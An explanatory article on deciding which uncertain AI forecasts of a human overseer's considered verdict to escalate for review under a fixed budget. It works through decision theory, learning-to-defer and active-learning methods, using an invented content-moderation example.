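# Choosing which uncertain cases deserve scarce human deliberation

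## What is a considered verdict, and why must it be rationed?

Many decisions rest on judgments that take people hours or days. A judge reads the file before ruling, and a doctor examines a patient before recommending treatment. An AI system that acts on someone's behalf can forecast what that person would decide after such thought and act on it at once. Some forecasts will be wrong, but the person has time to think carefully about only a few cases, so a person or a rule has to choose which ones. That choice determines which errors the person catches and which examples the system can learn from.

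### The terms

Suppose an AI system handles posts on an online platform from day to day, but the platform's head of policy, the overseer, has the final say on which posts stay up. A *fast judgment* is what a person says about a case within seconds or a minute, as when the head of policy glances at a post and says "remove". A *considered verdict* is what the overseer would decide after time, research and reflection. After reading the whole thread and looking up the slang, the head of policy leaves the same post up.

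*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) draws on long-standing findings in psychology to argue that evaluations people form in the moment can differ systematically from those they form after reflection or new information, partly because quick evaluations rely on surface cues such as fluency. Some quick answers may not reflect any opinion at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined the ratings people give to train language models. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority's view of what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

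A considered verdict is usually hypothetical, because nobody has done the deliberation it would require. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment*, slides from an early pilot study, defines the target as one person's judgment after long deliberation and research, "e.g. 5 days". In the slides' example, an imagined judge assesses a politician's claim to have cut the size of government. The judge puts the claim's chance of being true at 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% and then 25% some minutes later, and 0% at the end. Evans targets the person's verdict rather than the truth for two reasons. Many of the judgments that matter depend on preferences, and the "true" labels in such datasets are themselves expert judgments, some of them mistaken.

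Deliberative polling is a real-world version of the same idea for groups. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the political scientist James Fishkin developed it in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Organisers poll participants before and after they deliberate, and average opinion often shifts substantially.

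The *predictor* is the model that forecasts the considered verdict. For example, after training on several thousand past verdicts, it might give an 80% chance that the head of policy would remove a certain post. *Escalation* means sending a case to the overseer for deliberation instead of acting on the forecast, as when the system holds a post back and sends the whole thread to the head of policy. The *review budget* is the number of cases, or hours, that the overseer can give in a period, such as 20 posts a day. Courts have similar limits. According to *Large-Language Memorization During the Classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (2025), that court receives 7,000 to 8,000 new cases each year and reviews about 80.

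The budget is small because deliberation is slow. A single label could take five hours, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, a research non-profit that worked on machine learning for deliberation. At that rate, labelling 1,000 cases a day would take 5,000 hours, or more than 600 people working full time. Hiring them would not fully solve the problem, because they would give their own verdicts rather than the overseer's.

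A predictor has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, of 100 posts to which it gives a 90% chance of removal, the overseer would on reflection remove about 90. Calibration alone is of little use. If the overseer removes 30% of all posts, a predictor that gives every post a 30% chance of removal is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between posts. A predictor also needs to discriminate, which means giving higher probabilities to the posts that the overseer would remove.

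A forecast of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Reducible uncertainty* (also called epistemic) is the kind that more verdicts would remove. For example, a new slogan may be hard to predict because the predictor's data include no ruling on it, and one ruling would settle the question. *Irreducible uncertainty* (also called aleatoric) remains however many verdicts the predictor is given. For example, whether a remark is a threat or a joke may depend on a private history between two users that the predictor can't access.

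Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty (the part that more data removes) contradicts the usual way of measuring it (how much a hidden fact, if known, would reveal about the answer). The proof uses two kinds of case and one hidden fact, which is equally likely to be yes or no. In the first kind, the verdict is a coin toss whatever the hidden fact. In the second, the verdict equals the hidden fact. The measure counts the doubt about the second kind as wholly epistemic, because knowing the hidden fact would settle the verdict. But if all past verdicts concern the first kind, collecting more of them leaves the forecast for the second kind at 50%, while a single verdict on the second kind removes the doubt. Young also treats the case where verdicts are slightly noisy and a small share η of them fall on the second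 kind. The number of verdicts needed then grows in proportion to 1/η.

Whether uncertainty is reducible thus always depends on which verdicts could be given. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) likewise ties the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty to how the training data are produced, and *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the split depends on the class of models allowed. The predictor's information matters too, since a predictor that could read the two users' private messages might learn to tell their threats from their jokes. For choosing cases, it is useful to call uncertainty reducible only if the overseer could remove it by giving verdicts on cases that actually arrive, with the predictor using the information it has now.

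### The 2018 project on slow judgments

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues at Oxford and Ought made the first sustained attempt to build a predictor of this kind in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). Because datasets of careful judgments are expensive, while quick guesses about the same questions cost almost nothing, they asked whether a model could learn from many fast judgments and a few slow ones.

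The project used two tasks. In the estimation task, participants judged whether one quantity was smaller than another (does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg?) without looking anything up. In the political task, they could use a search engine to judge whether a public figure's statement was true, and the correct answers came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Participants gave each judgment three times, as a probability. They had 15 seconds, then another 60, then another 180 for estimation, and 30, then another 90, then another 360 for political claims. The slowest judgments therefore came after at most about four minutes in one task and eight in the other, much less than five days, and participants could stop sooner. The project gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, mostly volunteers who wanted to get better at probabilistic judgment.

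The researchers scored the models on how well they predicted held-back slow judgments, using mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual probabilities. They then simulated a tight budget by removing up to 97% of the slow judgments from the training data.

| Mean squared error (lower is better) | Political claims | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Best method, all slow judgments in the training data | 0.123 | 0.098 |
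| Best method, 97% of slow judgments hidden | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Average response, given the true answer | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Always guessing 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |

On political claims, even the best method improved on a constant guess of 50% by only 0.014, and hiding 97% of the slow judgments cut that gain to 0.010. On estimation, the gain fell from 0.040 to 0.026. Keeping around two thirds of the gain is only weak support for rationing, because the gain was small to begin with. The method that did best with the full data pooled everyone's answers to a question and ignored both the question's wording and who was answering.

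The project did not test which slow judgments are worth collecting. Evans and colleagues drew their test set at random, and for the hidden training judgments they give fixed shares but no rule for picking one judgment over another. They compared larger and smaller amounts of slow data, but not different ways of choosing the same amount. The earlier pilot came a little closer. Evans held the total cost of human time fixed, varied the mix of quick and slower judgments, and concluded that including some research and calculation time helped the models. That result concerns how to divide the hours between kinds of judgment, but leaves open which questions should get the slower ones.

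The researchers judged the dataset a failure for several reasons. Extra time made people more accurate, but by less than the team had hoped, so fast and slow judgments were too similar. Differences between people were hard to separate from noise. The median participant answered only five questions in a task, and the team could not rule out that the best two thirds of participants in the estimation task were all equally good. The answers also carried little information, because people gave 95 to 100% on the many easy questions and stayed near 50% on the hard ones. Finally, each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the language models of the time to learn anything from the wording. A model that learns only from other people's answers has no basis for predicting judgments on a new question that nobody has answered.

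Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) reports that two team members predicted the slow judgments by hand about as well as the simple statistical models did, which suggests that the data held few patterns for a more sophisticated algorithm to find. One of the founders had spent about 400 hours on the project for what the update calls "relatively little scientific gain". Ought still thought the problem was important, but put further work on hold.

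### What language models have changed

Language models have removed one of the 2018 obstacles. Because they can read the question, they can make a prediction about a new case without first needing other people's answers. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on how well they forecast careful verdicts.

PolitiFact allows the most direct comparison with 2018. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce the site's verdicts on its six-point scale. Standard models given only the claim and its source reached an F1 score of 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect and all six verdicts count equally. The best model reached 0.90 when given summaries of the site's own articles. Those summaries state the verdict, so the higher score measures how well a model can find and copy an answer and is little evidence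 that it can forecast one. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better without the summaries.

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works at a legal-AI company, tested whether more recent models could forecast court rulings. Saka gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked for the probability that the court had found a violation. The two models scored 0.83 and 0.85 on discrimination, the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn violation above a randomly drawn non-violation. A simple statistical model that counts words scored 0.84. The two language models were poorly calibrated, and their stated probabilities missed the observed frequencies by 16 and 21 percentage points on average. Part of that gap may come from the sample, because Saka made half the cases violations,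 whereas the court had found violations in about 90% of the full test set.

An overseer is one person with a record, so the closest comparison is a study of individual judges. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had ten models predict how a US Supreme Court justice would answer the central question of a case. The models saw a profile of the justice's legal philosophy, which language models had compiled from earlier opinions, but not the justice's name. Each of the 110 cases appeared once from the majority's side and once from the dissent's, so a model without the profile would score exactly 50%. With the profile, the models averaged 62% and the best reached 71%.

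The average combines very different results for majority opinions and dissents. Without a profile, the models sided with the court's majority about 91% of the time, perhaps partly because these rulings are public and some were in the training data. With a profile, they correctly predicted about 83% of the majority opinions but only 41% of the dissents. The weak result on dissents matters because a predictor needs an overseer's own verdicts to learn where that overseer departs from the common view.

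Other researchers have tested whether models can reproduce the way people change their minds through deliberation. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) compared simulated voters with 526 American voters in a 2019 deliberative poll. On questions about the opposing party, the real voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale, while hostility among voters simulated with GPT-5.1 rose by 0.50 points. With three other models, hostility fell five to seven times as much as it did among the real voters, and with a fifth it barely changed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which received only the briefing material, while the real voters also took part in moderated discussion.

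*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) did include discussion, and used newer models such as GPT-6-sol. It simulated a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors. Opinion in the real panel barely changed over the three-day session, with 59% in favour of resuming before and after. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting, and support for resuming ranged from 31% to 49%. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly what the real panel had recommended, every one answered correctly.

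Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found a similar distortion on a logic puzzle with a correct answer. Of the 45 human groups in which every member spoke, 51% ended unanimous, compared with 85% and 96% of the model groups that started from the same initial answers.

These simulations work from thin descriptions of strangers, such as age, region and party, or from a single earlier answer. An overseer who has left thousands of verdicts on similar cases should be easier to simulate, so the failures do not show that the task is hopeless, but they are a reason not to replace the overseer's deliberation with a simulation of it. The newer work mostly does not answer the question left open by the 2018 project. Saka does let a system pass uncertain cases to a lawyer, but that part of the study counts the errors caught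 on those cases. None of these studies tests which verdicts would teach a predictor the most.

### A thousand cases and twenty reviews

In an invented example, the platform's system handles 1,000 posts a day, and the head of policy can deliberate on 20 of them. The posts fall into four groups.

Five are one-off cases, unlike each other or any earlier case, such as a post that may reveal the name of a protected witness. The predictor's confidence is fairly high for each, but a mistake would do serious harm. Another 400 all use the same new slogan, which the overseer has never ruled on. The considered verdict would be the same for all 400, but the predictor cannot predict what it would be. A further 95 depend on details the predictor has no access to, like the private history between two users, and the verdict on each is independent of the others. The remaining 500 are routine.

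The unit of loss is one wrong decision on a routine post. A group's expected loss is the number of cases times the chance of a wrong forecast times the loss from each error.

| Group | Cases per day | Chance that the forecast is wrong | Cost of an error | Expected daily loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off cases | 5 | 10% | 100 | 50 |
| Cases under one unsettled rule | 400 | 50% (all go the same way) | 1 | 200 |
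| Cases that turn on unseen details | 95 | 50% | 2 | 95 |
| Routine cases | 500 | 1% (stated) | 1 | 5 |
| All cases | 1,000 | | | 350 |

The 1% for routine cases is the predictor's own figure, and nobody has yet checked it against the overseer's verdicts.

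## How much does deliberation save on the case in hand?

Deliberation saves something on a case only if it changes what the system does. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the head of policy would remove a post. If the head of policy spends an hour reading the thread and then removes the post, the hour has saved nothing on that case. If the head of policy instead decides to leave the post up, the hour has prevented all the harm of a wrongful removal. Nobody knows beforehand which will happen, so the value of the review is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

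### The value of one review

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out this average for business managers who can investigate before they decide. They compare the act that looks best on present knowledge with the act the manager would choose after learning the facts. The average gain from switching is the *expected value of perfect information*. It equals the expected loss from deciding at once, so no investigation can be worth more. A real investigation usually leaves some doubt, so it saves less. Subtracting its cost from the expected saving gives what they call the expected net gain.

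For an overseer, the same calculation reads:

immediate value = expected loss of acting on the forecast − expected loss that remains after deliberation

net gain = immediate value − price of the review

For example, the predictor gives an 80% chance that the head of policy would remove a post, and a mistake in either direction counts as a loss of 1. Removing the post at once has an expected loss of 0.2. If deliberation produces the considered verdict, it eliminates that loss, so its immediate value is 0.2. If each review counts as a loss of 0.05, the net gain is 0.15. About one in five such reviews will prevent a loss of 1, and the rest will confirm the forecast and save nothing.

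A considered verdict counts as perfect information here because it is what the predictor forecasts. A half-hour review may not produce a considered verdict, and overseers also make mistakes, so some loss can remain after deliberation.

### Chow's rule and unequal costs

If every error causes the same loss, every review takes the same amount of time and deliberation always gives the right answer, the immediate value of deliberation is the chance that the forecast is wrong times the loss from an error. The system should escalate whenever that product exceeds the loss from spending time on a review. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which deals with pattern-recognition systems that can "reject" an input instead of classifying it. For any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer cases. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a review,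 the system acts on forecasts below 10% or above 90% and escalates everything in between.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. A case exactly on a 10% threshold has a 10% chance of being an error, so the number of cases at each threshold gives the expected number of errors among them. A platform could therefore estimate its error rate without any verdicts, provided that the predictor's probabilities are right.

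In practice, some mistakes are often worse than others. Let *p* be the chance that the considered verdict is "remove", *a* the loss from leaving up a post that should go, and *b* the loss from removing a post that should stay. Leaving the post up has an expected loss of *pa*, and removing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*b*. The system takes whichever act has the smaller expected loss, so the immediate value of a perfect review equals that smaller loss. If the reviewer's time is worth *d* per review, escalation is worthwhile when *p* is above *d*/*a* and below 1 − *d*/*b*.

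| Chance that the verdict is "remove" | Immediate value if both errors cost 1 | Immediate value if wrongly leaving a post up costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 9% | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When both mistakes are equally bad, the post most worth reviewing is the one at 50%. When wrongly leaving a post up is ten times as bad as wrongly removing it, the post most worth reviewing is the one at about 9%, which looks fairly safe from the forecast alone. The immediate value in the last column never exceeds the loss from the less serious mistake, because the system can always take the cautious action. If leaving a post up might be a disaster and removing it would do almost no harm, the system should remove it and save the review for another post.

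All of this depends on how accurate the probabilities are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Another approach is to estimate the expected loss of each forecast. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing so on a standard set of small photographs. One trains a model directly on the losses of past predictions. The other estimates the probability of each possible answer and calculates the expected loss from them. For a weak classifier whose average loss was 1.30, the best estimate built from probabilities was off by 0.28 on average, and the best direct estimate by 1.09. The probabilities behind the better estimate came from a stronger model than the classifier itself, so a platform might benefit from having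 a second predictor estimate the risk of the first one's forecasts.

### How much better the reviewer does

Chow's rule treats every review as equally good. In practice, an overseer may settle one doubtful post in five minutes but stay as unsure as the predictor about another. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) includes the reviewer's accuracy in the calculation. It is an early paper on *learning to defer*, in which a model learns both what to predict and when to hand a case to a particular decision-maker.

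Training penalises the combined system. If the model answers, it pays 1 for a mistake. If it defers, it pays according to how the expert does on that same case. In the general form that *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives, the penalty for deferring is α if the expert errs, plus a fixed charge β for the consultation. The best policy therefore escalates when

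chance that the model is wrong > α × chance that the expert is wrong + β

This is the same as Chow's rule if the expert never errs, but a fallible expert can reverse the order of two cases. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.05. On one post, the model has a 30% chance of being wrong and the overseer has a 2% chance after half an hour, so a review avoids a loss of 0.28. On another, the model has a 45% chance of being wrong and the overseer has a 42% chance. The second forecast is less certain, but reviewing it avoids a loss of only 0.03, which is less than β, so the review is not worthwhile.

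Using three types of decision-maker, Madras and colleagues compared learning to defer with rejection learning, in which the model hands over cases without regard to who receives them. The combined system was more accurate at every deferral rate when the model had learned to defer. Under rejection learning, the first 10% of cases the model handed over were not much better choices for deferral than the last 10%.

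Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) showed how to train such a system from samples of the expert's decisions. The penalty is very hard to minimise directly because it jumps between values. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute and proved that, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimising the substitute also minimises the real penalty. The problem is harder when the model is restricted. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) recount later work showing that training on the 2020 substitute can miss a perfect division of labour between model and expert, even when one of the available models would achieve it. They derive substitutes without this defect for systems with several experts.

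These methods need both the expert's decision and the right answer for each training case. For an overseer, the right answer is the considered verdict. To learn where a half-hour review falls short, the overseer would have to decide some cases twice, once in half an hour and once at length, and the extra hours would come out of the same budget.

### When a second opinion does harm

Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, measured the gap between finding errors and fixing them. Their system classifies a news article's attitude to a named person or organisation as negative, neutral or positive. They took the 10% of predictions in which the main classifier was least confident and tried several correction methods on the same cases. The corrections came from other models rather than people. One method used a backup classifier, another averaged the two classifiers'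 probabilities, and a third used a language model, Gemma 3 27B, which was given the main classifier's answer before producing its own.

Selecting cases by low confidence worked well for finding errors. On SentiCoref, a collection of Slovenian news, the main classifier was wrong on 20% of all cases and 42% of the selected ones (90 of 216). The corrections were much less successful. The score in the last column runs from 0 to 100 and gives the three attitudes equal weight, however rare they are.

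| Correction applied to the same 216 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup classifier | 24 | 59 | −3.30 |
| Average of the two classifiers | 20 | 42 | −2.52 |
| Language model, target's name hidden | 8 | 17 | +0.09 |
| Language model, target's name shown | 11 | 9 | +0.90 |
| Perfect correction (hypothetical) | 90 | 0 | +9.14 |

The best correction achieved about a tenth of the possible gain, and its 95% interval, from −0.28 to +2.31, includes zero. The reviewers' overall quality did not predict which would help. Working alone on every case, the language model scored 10.7 points below the main classifier, and the backup classifier only 6.4 below. The language model was still the better reviewer, perhaps because it was given the main classifier's answer and mostly kept it. The ranking changed again on an English collection, where averaging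 the two classifiers gained 1.51 of a possible 5.05 points. Raising the share of cases sent for review from 10% to 20% improved the result in only seven of 18 comparisons.

An overseer should change far fewer right answers to wrong ones than a backup classifier does, since the standard is the overseer's own considered judgment. Even so, to measure the immediate value of reviews, a platform would have to check what they changed, which would give a figure like the 0.90. Counting errors among its doubtful forecasts would instead give a figure like the 9.14 points.

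### What a fixed budget does to the price

So far, somebody has had to set the threshold for review, meaning the loss a review must avoid to be worth doing. A fixed budget determines that threshold instead. The head of policy will review 20 posts today, so reviewing one post means giving up the loss that a review of another would have avoided. The best way to reduce the loss from today's errors is to rank the posts by immediate value and work down the list until the reviews run out. The threshold is then the immediate value of the best post left out. It rises on a day with many doubtful posts where a mistake would do a lot of harm, and falls on a quiet day. If some reviews take longer than others, the ranking should use the loss avoided per hour.

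Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, built a price of this kind into a system at the online retailer Wayfair. The system checks whether a product photograph satisfies 11 rules, such as showing no people and no added text. A small router estimates how likely a language model is to be right in a quick setting and in a slower reasoning setting. It chooses the reasoning setting only if the improvement exceeds a price λ times the extra computing cost, and sends the photograph to a person if both settings are likely to fail. During training, λ rises whenever spending goes over budget and falls whenever it goes under.

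On 1,405 test photographs, the quick setting alone was right 68.0% of the time and the reasoning setting 69.3%. The full system reached 82.8% while sending 21.7% of the photographs to people. A simpler rule based on the models' stated confidence reached 82.0% with 20.0% reviewed, a difference well within the margin of error. Lyu and colleagues count every reviewed photograph as correct, so some of the gain would have appeared under any rule that sent as many photographs to people. Sending 21.7% at random would have lifted the quick setting to about 75%. The rest of the gain comes mostly from sending people the photographs that the models were likely to get wrong. The quick setting was right on only 40% of those photographs and the reasoning setting on 34%.

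The thresholds that Lyu and colleagues tuned for human review kept referrals under 20% on the tuning data but referred 21.7% of new photographs. On a platform with 1,000 posts a day, an overrun of 1.7 percentage points would mean 17 extra reviews a day for someone who has time for 20. Ranking the day's posts together keeps the number of reviews fixed, but posts have to wait in a queue.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, studied how much a fixed number of human reviews can improve classification. Their system rejects cases with forecasts below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one and sends the rest to a person. If all errors count equally, it is best to review the cases with forecasts nearest 50%. The range to review shifts if the goal is a high F1 score, which ignores correct rejections. In simulations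 where most forecasts were near 0 or 1, the highest F1 score achievable by reviewing 20% of cases was about 0.93, and each further review improved the score less than the one before.

Muric and Minton also applied the method to a working system that matches records of the same person or company. They estimated an F1 score above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. They had no verified answers for the pairs, so they calculated the score from the system's own probabilities, assuming that these are calibrated and that reviewers never err. The calculation would give the same result even if the system were confidently wrong about a large group of pairs.

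### Confident errors

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did have answers to check against. JEV is a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. In the main test, it judged which of two responses to a question was better. The system accepted JEV's verdict if its confidence was at least 0.9, and otherwise left the decision to the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra. The team fixed this threshold before testing it on 1,610 pairs. The system escalated 31.5% of the pairs, including 85% of those JEV got wrong. Its overall accuracy was 93.4%, slightly better than the 92.5% GPT-6 achieved alone, and it cost 41% as much.

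JEV gave the other 15% of its wrong verdicts with confidence. This share varies by model, and better models don't necessarily have a smaller one. Li and colleagues counted each model's errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more on two sets of pairs, the mostly routine RewardBench and the harder JudgeBench.

| Share of a model's errors made at a confidence of 0.9 or more | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
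| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

GPT-6 makes far fewer errors than JEV on the harder set, but a confidence threshold would catch a smaller proportion of them.

Confident errors are also more common when something misleads the model. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was written more elaborately, and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 removed most of these errors but meant escalating 76% of those pairs. On general questions with no reference text, JEV agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, while its average confidence was 0.91. Its confidence on these questions carried no information about which verdicts were right, so no threshold would have helped.

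Li and colleagues set their threshold on small labelled samples. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold that escalated the fewest cases while seeming to lose no more than two points of accuracy carried about a 45% risk of losing more than that. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points cut the risk to about 5%, but escalated more cases. An overseer has less room for such caution, because the head of policy can review only 2% of cases, while JEV's system could escalate almost a third.

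### The twenty reviews

In the invented example from the previous section, the posts have the following immediate values, assuming that a review always yields the considered verdict.

| Group | Cases per day | Immediate value per case | Reviews | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off cases | 5 | 10% × 100 = 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Cases that turn on unseen details | 95 | 50% × 2 = 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Cases under one unsettled rule | 400 | 50% × 1 = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
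| Routine cases | 500 | 1% × 1 = 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The 20 reviews cut the daily loss by 65, from 350 to 285. Reviewing 20 posts at random would cut it by 7 on average. Reviewing the 20 posts with the least certain forecasts would cut it by about 12, because those posts would come from the two groups at 50% and include none of the five one-off cases. A threshold of 0.9 like the one for JEV would also miss those five cases, since the predictor's confidence in each is 90%.

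The best candidate left unreviewed is another post where the right decision depends on unseen details, so each review used elsewhere gives up a benefit of 1. That forgone benefit stays at 1 until the overseer can manage 100 reviews a day, and then drops to 0.5.

This ranking depends on two assumptions. First, reviewing a one-off case is worth 10 only if both possible mistakes are serious. Suppose the forecast for the post about the protected witness is "leave it up", and wrongly removing it would mean a loss of just 1. The system could then remove it as a precaution, at an expected loss of 0.9, and reviewing it would be worth less than reviewing a post with unseen details. Second, reviewing a post with unseen details is worth 1 only if the overseer can find out the details the predictor doesn't have, for instance by asking the two users about their history. If the overseer still got more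 than a quarter of these posts wrong, the 15 reviews would avoid more loss if used on posts with the new slogan.

The slogan posts get no reviews, although they account for 200 of the remaining 285 units of loss. Reviewing one is valued at only 0.5 because the calculation includes the loss a verdict avoids on that post and leaves out the other 399.

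## How much does one verdict teach the predictor?

One verdict on the new slogan would tell the system what to do with the other 399 slogan posts that day, and with 400 more the next. The *learning value* of a verdict is the expected loss that it avoids on later cases by improving the predictor:

learning value = expected loss on later cases now − expected loss on later cases once the predictor has the verdict

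Nobody knows the verdict beforehand, so the last term is an average over the possible verdicts, weighted by their current probabilities. In the invented example, the loss on slogan posts falls from 200 a day to zero whichever way the head of policy rules. A verdict that depends on unseen details of a post does not change the loss on later posts.

Both kinds of post have a forecast of 50%, so the forecast alone does not show which verdict is worth having. *Active learning* is the branch of machine learning in which a learner chooses which examples people label. Researchers in this field have devised several scores that estimate the value of a label in advance.

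### Choosing the least certain case

The simplest score is the forecast's distance from 50%. Lewis and Gale (1994) used it in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* and called the method *uncertainty sampling*. The classifier gives every unlabelled item a probability, a person labels the few items closest to 50%, the classifier retrains on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats.

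Lewis and Gale tested the method on 319,463 news titles and ten topics, each of which covered less than 0.5% of the titles. They started with three examples of a topic and let the classifier choose 996 more titles, four at a time. For most topics, random selection needed 100,000 titles or more to match the result, and in some cases the method reduced the number of titles needed 500-fold. Random selection did badly because a random 1,000 titles would include at most about five on the topic. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. On six of the ten topics, the classifier trained on the 999 titles did better than the same classifier trained on the whole collection, so the training procedure must have made poor use of large samples.

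Uncertainty sampling would work badly on the platform almost from the start. On the first day, 495 posts have a forecast of 50%. If the predictor retrains after every verdict, then once the head of policy rules on one slogan post, the other 399 are no longer uncertain. The posts with unseen details stay at 50% however many verdicts the predictor sees, so they take the other 19 reviews that day and all 20 the next. Those reviews prevent errors on the posts themselves but teach the predictor nothing.

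### Trying out each possible verdict

Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, objected that uncertainty sampling often picks outliers, whose labels do not help with the bulk of later cases. Their alternative, *expected error reduction*, estimates the learning value directly. For the platform, it would work like this:

1. Take one post and suppose that the verdict is "remove".
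2. Add that verdict to the training data, retrain the predictor, and use its new probabilities to estimate the loss on all the other posts.
3. Do the same supposing that the verdict is "leave up".
4. Average the two losses, weighted by the current probability of each verdict.
5. Repeat this for every post, and escalate the one with the lowest average.

Either verdict on a slogan post lowers the estimated loss on the day's other posts by 199.5, while a verdict on a post with unseen details leaves that loss unchanged.

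Roy and McCallum measured the loss by *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a forecast is. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A forecast of 50% has an entropy of one bit, a forecast of 90% has 0.47 bits and a certain forecast has none.

In their first test, a simple word-counting classifier sorted messages from two online discussion groups about computing. It started with six labelled messages and, with expected error reduction, needed 16 more to reach 77% accuracy. The next-best method, which picked typical messages on which several classifiers disagreed, needed 68 more. On a harder pair of groups, the disagreement-based method needed only about 1.6 times as many labels as expected error reduction. In the easier test, an average of 9.8 of the first ten messages chosen by expected error reduction were tutorials or lists of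 frequently asked questions, compared with 5.8 for the disagreement-based method. Such messages probably cover much of a group's vocabulary, so their labels help to classify many others.

One weakness of the method is that it relies on the predictor to estimate its own future loss, so a verdict that would make the predictor confidently wrong counts as an improvement. When Roy and McCallum estimated the share of wrong answers instead of the entropy, the method did no better than random selection, and they could not explain why. Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic (2013), in *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, point out that estimates of this kind give a loss of zero to a model that puts every case in the same class with complete certainty. They corrected for this by using the share of cases that should fall in each class.

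The other weakness is that the method needs a lot of computing. With 1,000 posts and two possible verdicts, choosing a single post takes 2,000 rounds of retraining. Roy and McCallum made this practical by testing only a sample of candidates and using a classifier that can learn from a new example by updating a few counts. Large modern models take much more computing to retrain.

### Information about the model

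Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid the retraining. Their score, known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), starts from many versions of the predictor that all fit the past verdicts reasonably well. In practice, a committee of a few predictors can stand in for them. The score is

BALD = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of each version's own forecast

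Uncertainty sampling uses only the first term. Subtracting the second removes the uncertainty that every version shares. Suppose half the versions give a 100% chance that slogan posts should go and the other half give 0%. The average forecast is 50%, which has an entropy of one bit, but each version's own forecast has zero entropy, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. For a post with unseen details, every version gives 50%, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0.

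The score is how much the verdict is expected to reduce uncertainty about which version is right. Houlsby and colleagues note that selecting by the first term alone can work very poorly in classification, because the learner keeps selecting cases near the boundary between classes or in regions where the answers are noisy.

BALD also doesn't require an estimate of how harmful an error would be or a forecast of which cases will arrive. Houlsby and colleagues count this as an advantage when those things are unknown. But a verdict can reveal a lot about the model without helping on any future case. For example, the predictor is 90% confident about each of the five one-off posts. If the remaining doubt about one of them comes entirely from disagreement between versions of the model that are each certain, BALD gives that post 0.47 bits, even though no later post will resemble it.

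Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) proved in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that this gap can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a model learns an unknown curve from measurements that are each informative only about nearby points. The task is to predict the curve between 0 and 1, but the model takes measurements at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve increases without limit, while the information gained about the stretch between 0 and 1 approaches zero.

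### Information about the predictions that matter

Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore measure how much a verdict would say about a case drawn at random from those the predictor will face. They call the score *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG:

EPIG = average, over future cases, of (entropy of the forecast now − expected entropy of the forecast after the verdict)

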